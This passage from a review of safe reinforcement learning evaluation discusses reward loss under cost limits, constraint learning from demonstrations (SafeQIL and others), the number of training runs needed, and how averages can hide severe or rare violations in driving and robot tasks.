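The agent exceeded the limit at every setting, so the reward lost to a stricter limit cannot be calculated, even though reward appears unaffected. The results for 15 and 35 also come from a single run each.

Racing also accounts for little of the return. Plain PPO earned 1.3 points on this track. The researchers added a bonus from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, using captions that describe safe driving. The bonus is at most 0.1 points per step, or 100 per episode. An average score of 0.625 out of 1 would give 62.5 points, and adding PPO's 1.3 makes exactly 63.8. The near-constant return suggests that the agent collects about the same bonus whatever it does.

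In the study's main comparison, Tetteh and Fleming's preferred agent met the limit on average, with a return of 31.8, and they attribute its lower return to its safety. But part of the drop comes from a change in how the reward is calculated, because the agent has a gate that shrinks the bonus whenever the image model is unsure. Adding the gate also lowered the return from 64.3 to 44.5 on a track without obstacles, where every agent had zero cost, so the lower return there brought no gain in safety. A comparison of reward loss should use only the environment's own reward, even if the agents were trained on a different one.

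### When the agent has to learn the constraint

In the comparisons so far, the agent receives a cost signal. Papadopoulos and Vouros kept the task reward but replaced the cost signal with 40 demonstrations by a person at a keyboard, who never violated a constraint. Their method, SafeQIL, trains a classifier to recognise states like those in the demonstrations. In unfamiliar states, the agent receives a penalty instead of the task reward, and the algorithm discourages it from valuing those states above the most similar demonstrated state. The agent can therefore learn to return to familiar states after leaving them.

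The researchers compared SafeQIL with three other methods that learn from demonstrations, running each method three times. ICRL and VICRL infer the constraint and then train an agent to respect it, while SAC-GAIL imitates the demonstrator. The table shows the results for a task in which a robot earns reward for circling but must stay within boundaries. The last column is the share of unconstrained SAC's return that each method kept.

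| Agent | Return | Cost | Return kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, unconstrained | 58.8 | 392 | 100% |
| SafeQIL | 27.1 | 29.3 | 46% |
| VICRL | 26.3 | 5.5 | 45% |
| SAC-GAIL | 11.9 | 34.0 | 20% |
| ICRL | 8.2 | 34.1 | 14% |
| Human demonstrator | 24.3 | 0 | 41% |

SafeQIL kept more than twice as much reward as SAC-GAIL and ICRL at a similar cost. VICRL is the better choice on this task because it kept almost the same reward as SafeQIL with less than a fifth of the cost. This comparison uses the safer of two ICRL configurations. The other kept 48 percent of the return, but its cost was 178.

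On a navigation task with hazards, SafeQIL kept 19 percent of SAC's return and lowered the cost by 30 percent, from 49.2 to 34.2. On the two tasks with a car, its return was negative. The person kept 41 percent of SAC's return on the navigation task and 72 percent on a task where the car presses buttons, both at zero cost. A safe agent could therefore have earned at least that much, and the gap between SafeQIL's return and the person's came from learning. An agent that can't observe the cost can't aim for a particular cost limit, so comparisons between these methods mix different levels of safety.

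### How many training runs are enough

Two runs of the same algorithm can produce very different policies because they start from different random numbers. *CRAX* trained every method 20 times on each Level 1 task and calculated how uncertain the average final score would have been with fewer runs. The 95 percent confidence interval was about ±90 percent of the mean with two runs, ±40 percent with three, and ±22 percent with five. Beyond five runs, the interval narrowed slowly.

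Three runs are typically too few to establish a reward loss of 20 percent. With ten runs, the margin was about 5 percent on Goal and Circle but still about 30 percent on Push, Lift and Pathway, where agents sometimes fail to learn at all.

Reward loss is less certain than either return because it combines the errors of both. If the two returns on Goal at Level 1 each have an independent margin of 5 percent, the loss of 6 percent has a margin of about 7 percentage points, so there may be no loss. The loss of 55 percent on the humanoid speed task is much clearer, because even with a margin of 20 percent on each return, it would lie between about 42 and 67 percent.

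A few runs can produce a narrow interval by chance. On Push and Reach, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to agree. A researcher who stopped after three would have had no sign that the interval was misleading. Researchers should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and not stop early because the first few agree.

### Severe violations behind an acceptable average

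More runs make an average more precise, but the average can still hide the worst episodes. Tetteh and Fleming therefore counted the share of episodes over the limit and, separately, the share with more than four times the permitted cost, which they call catastrophes. In one set of 100 test episodes on unseen versions of the barricaded track, their preferred method had an average cost of 24.9, just within the limit of 25, but 18 percent of the episodes were over the limit and 8 percent were catastrophes. The cars had this record even while making almost no progress, with an average return of 0.07.

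In a MetaDrive experiment with medium traffic, a standard Lagrangian agent exceeded the limit in 51 percent of episodes and had catastrophes in 41 percent, so about four out of five violations were severe. The method with the image model reduced violations to 35 percent of episodes and catastrophes to 26 percent. The improvement therefore includes the worst episodes, although neither agent is close to safe.

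Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the number of violations and the total excess can point in different directions. If C is an episode's cost and B its budget, then

E[max(0, C − B)] = P(C > B) × E[C − B | C > B]

The average excess is the chance of a violation times the average size of a violation. One study examined agents that adapt to a new task from experience without changing their network's parameters. It compared a basic version with one that penalises actions with a high predicted cost, using a Lagrange multiplier updated after every episode.

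| Robot | Agent | Episodes over budget | Average excess when over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Basic | 36% | 6 |
| | With penalty | 18% | 12 |
| HalfCheetah | Basic | 12% | 20 |
| | With penalty | 16% | 13 |

On Ant, the agent with the penalty had half as many violations, but each was about twice as large, so the average excess was about 2.2 for both agents. The agent with the penalty had an 18 percent lower return. On HalfCheetah, it had a lower average cost and a slightly higher return, but it went over budget more often. On this task, the basic agent is therefore safer if any violation ruins the episode, and the agent with the penalty is safer if harm grows with the size of the violation.

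Very rare violations may not appear in the tests. If one episode in a thousand ends in a serious accident, a test of 128 episodes has an 88 percent chance of missing it. Even if all 128 episodes are free of violations, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the violation rate is 2.3 percent. To rule out a rate above one in a thousand at the same confidence, the designer needs about 3000 episodes without a violation. Running that many is practical in a fast simulator but rarely on a physical robot.
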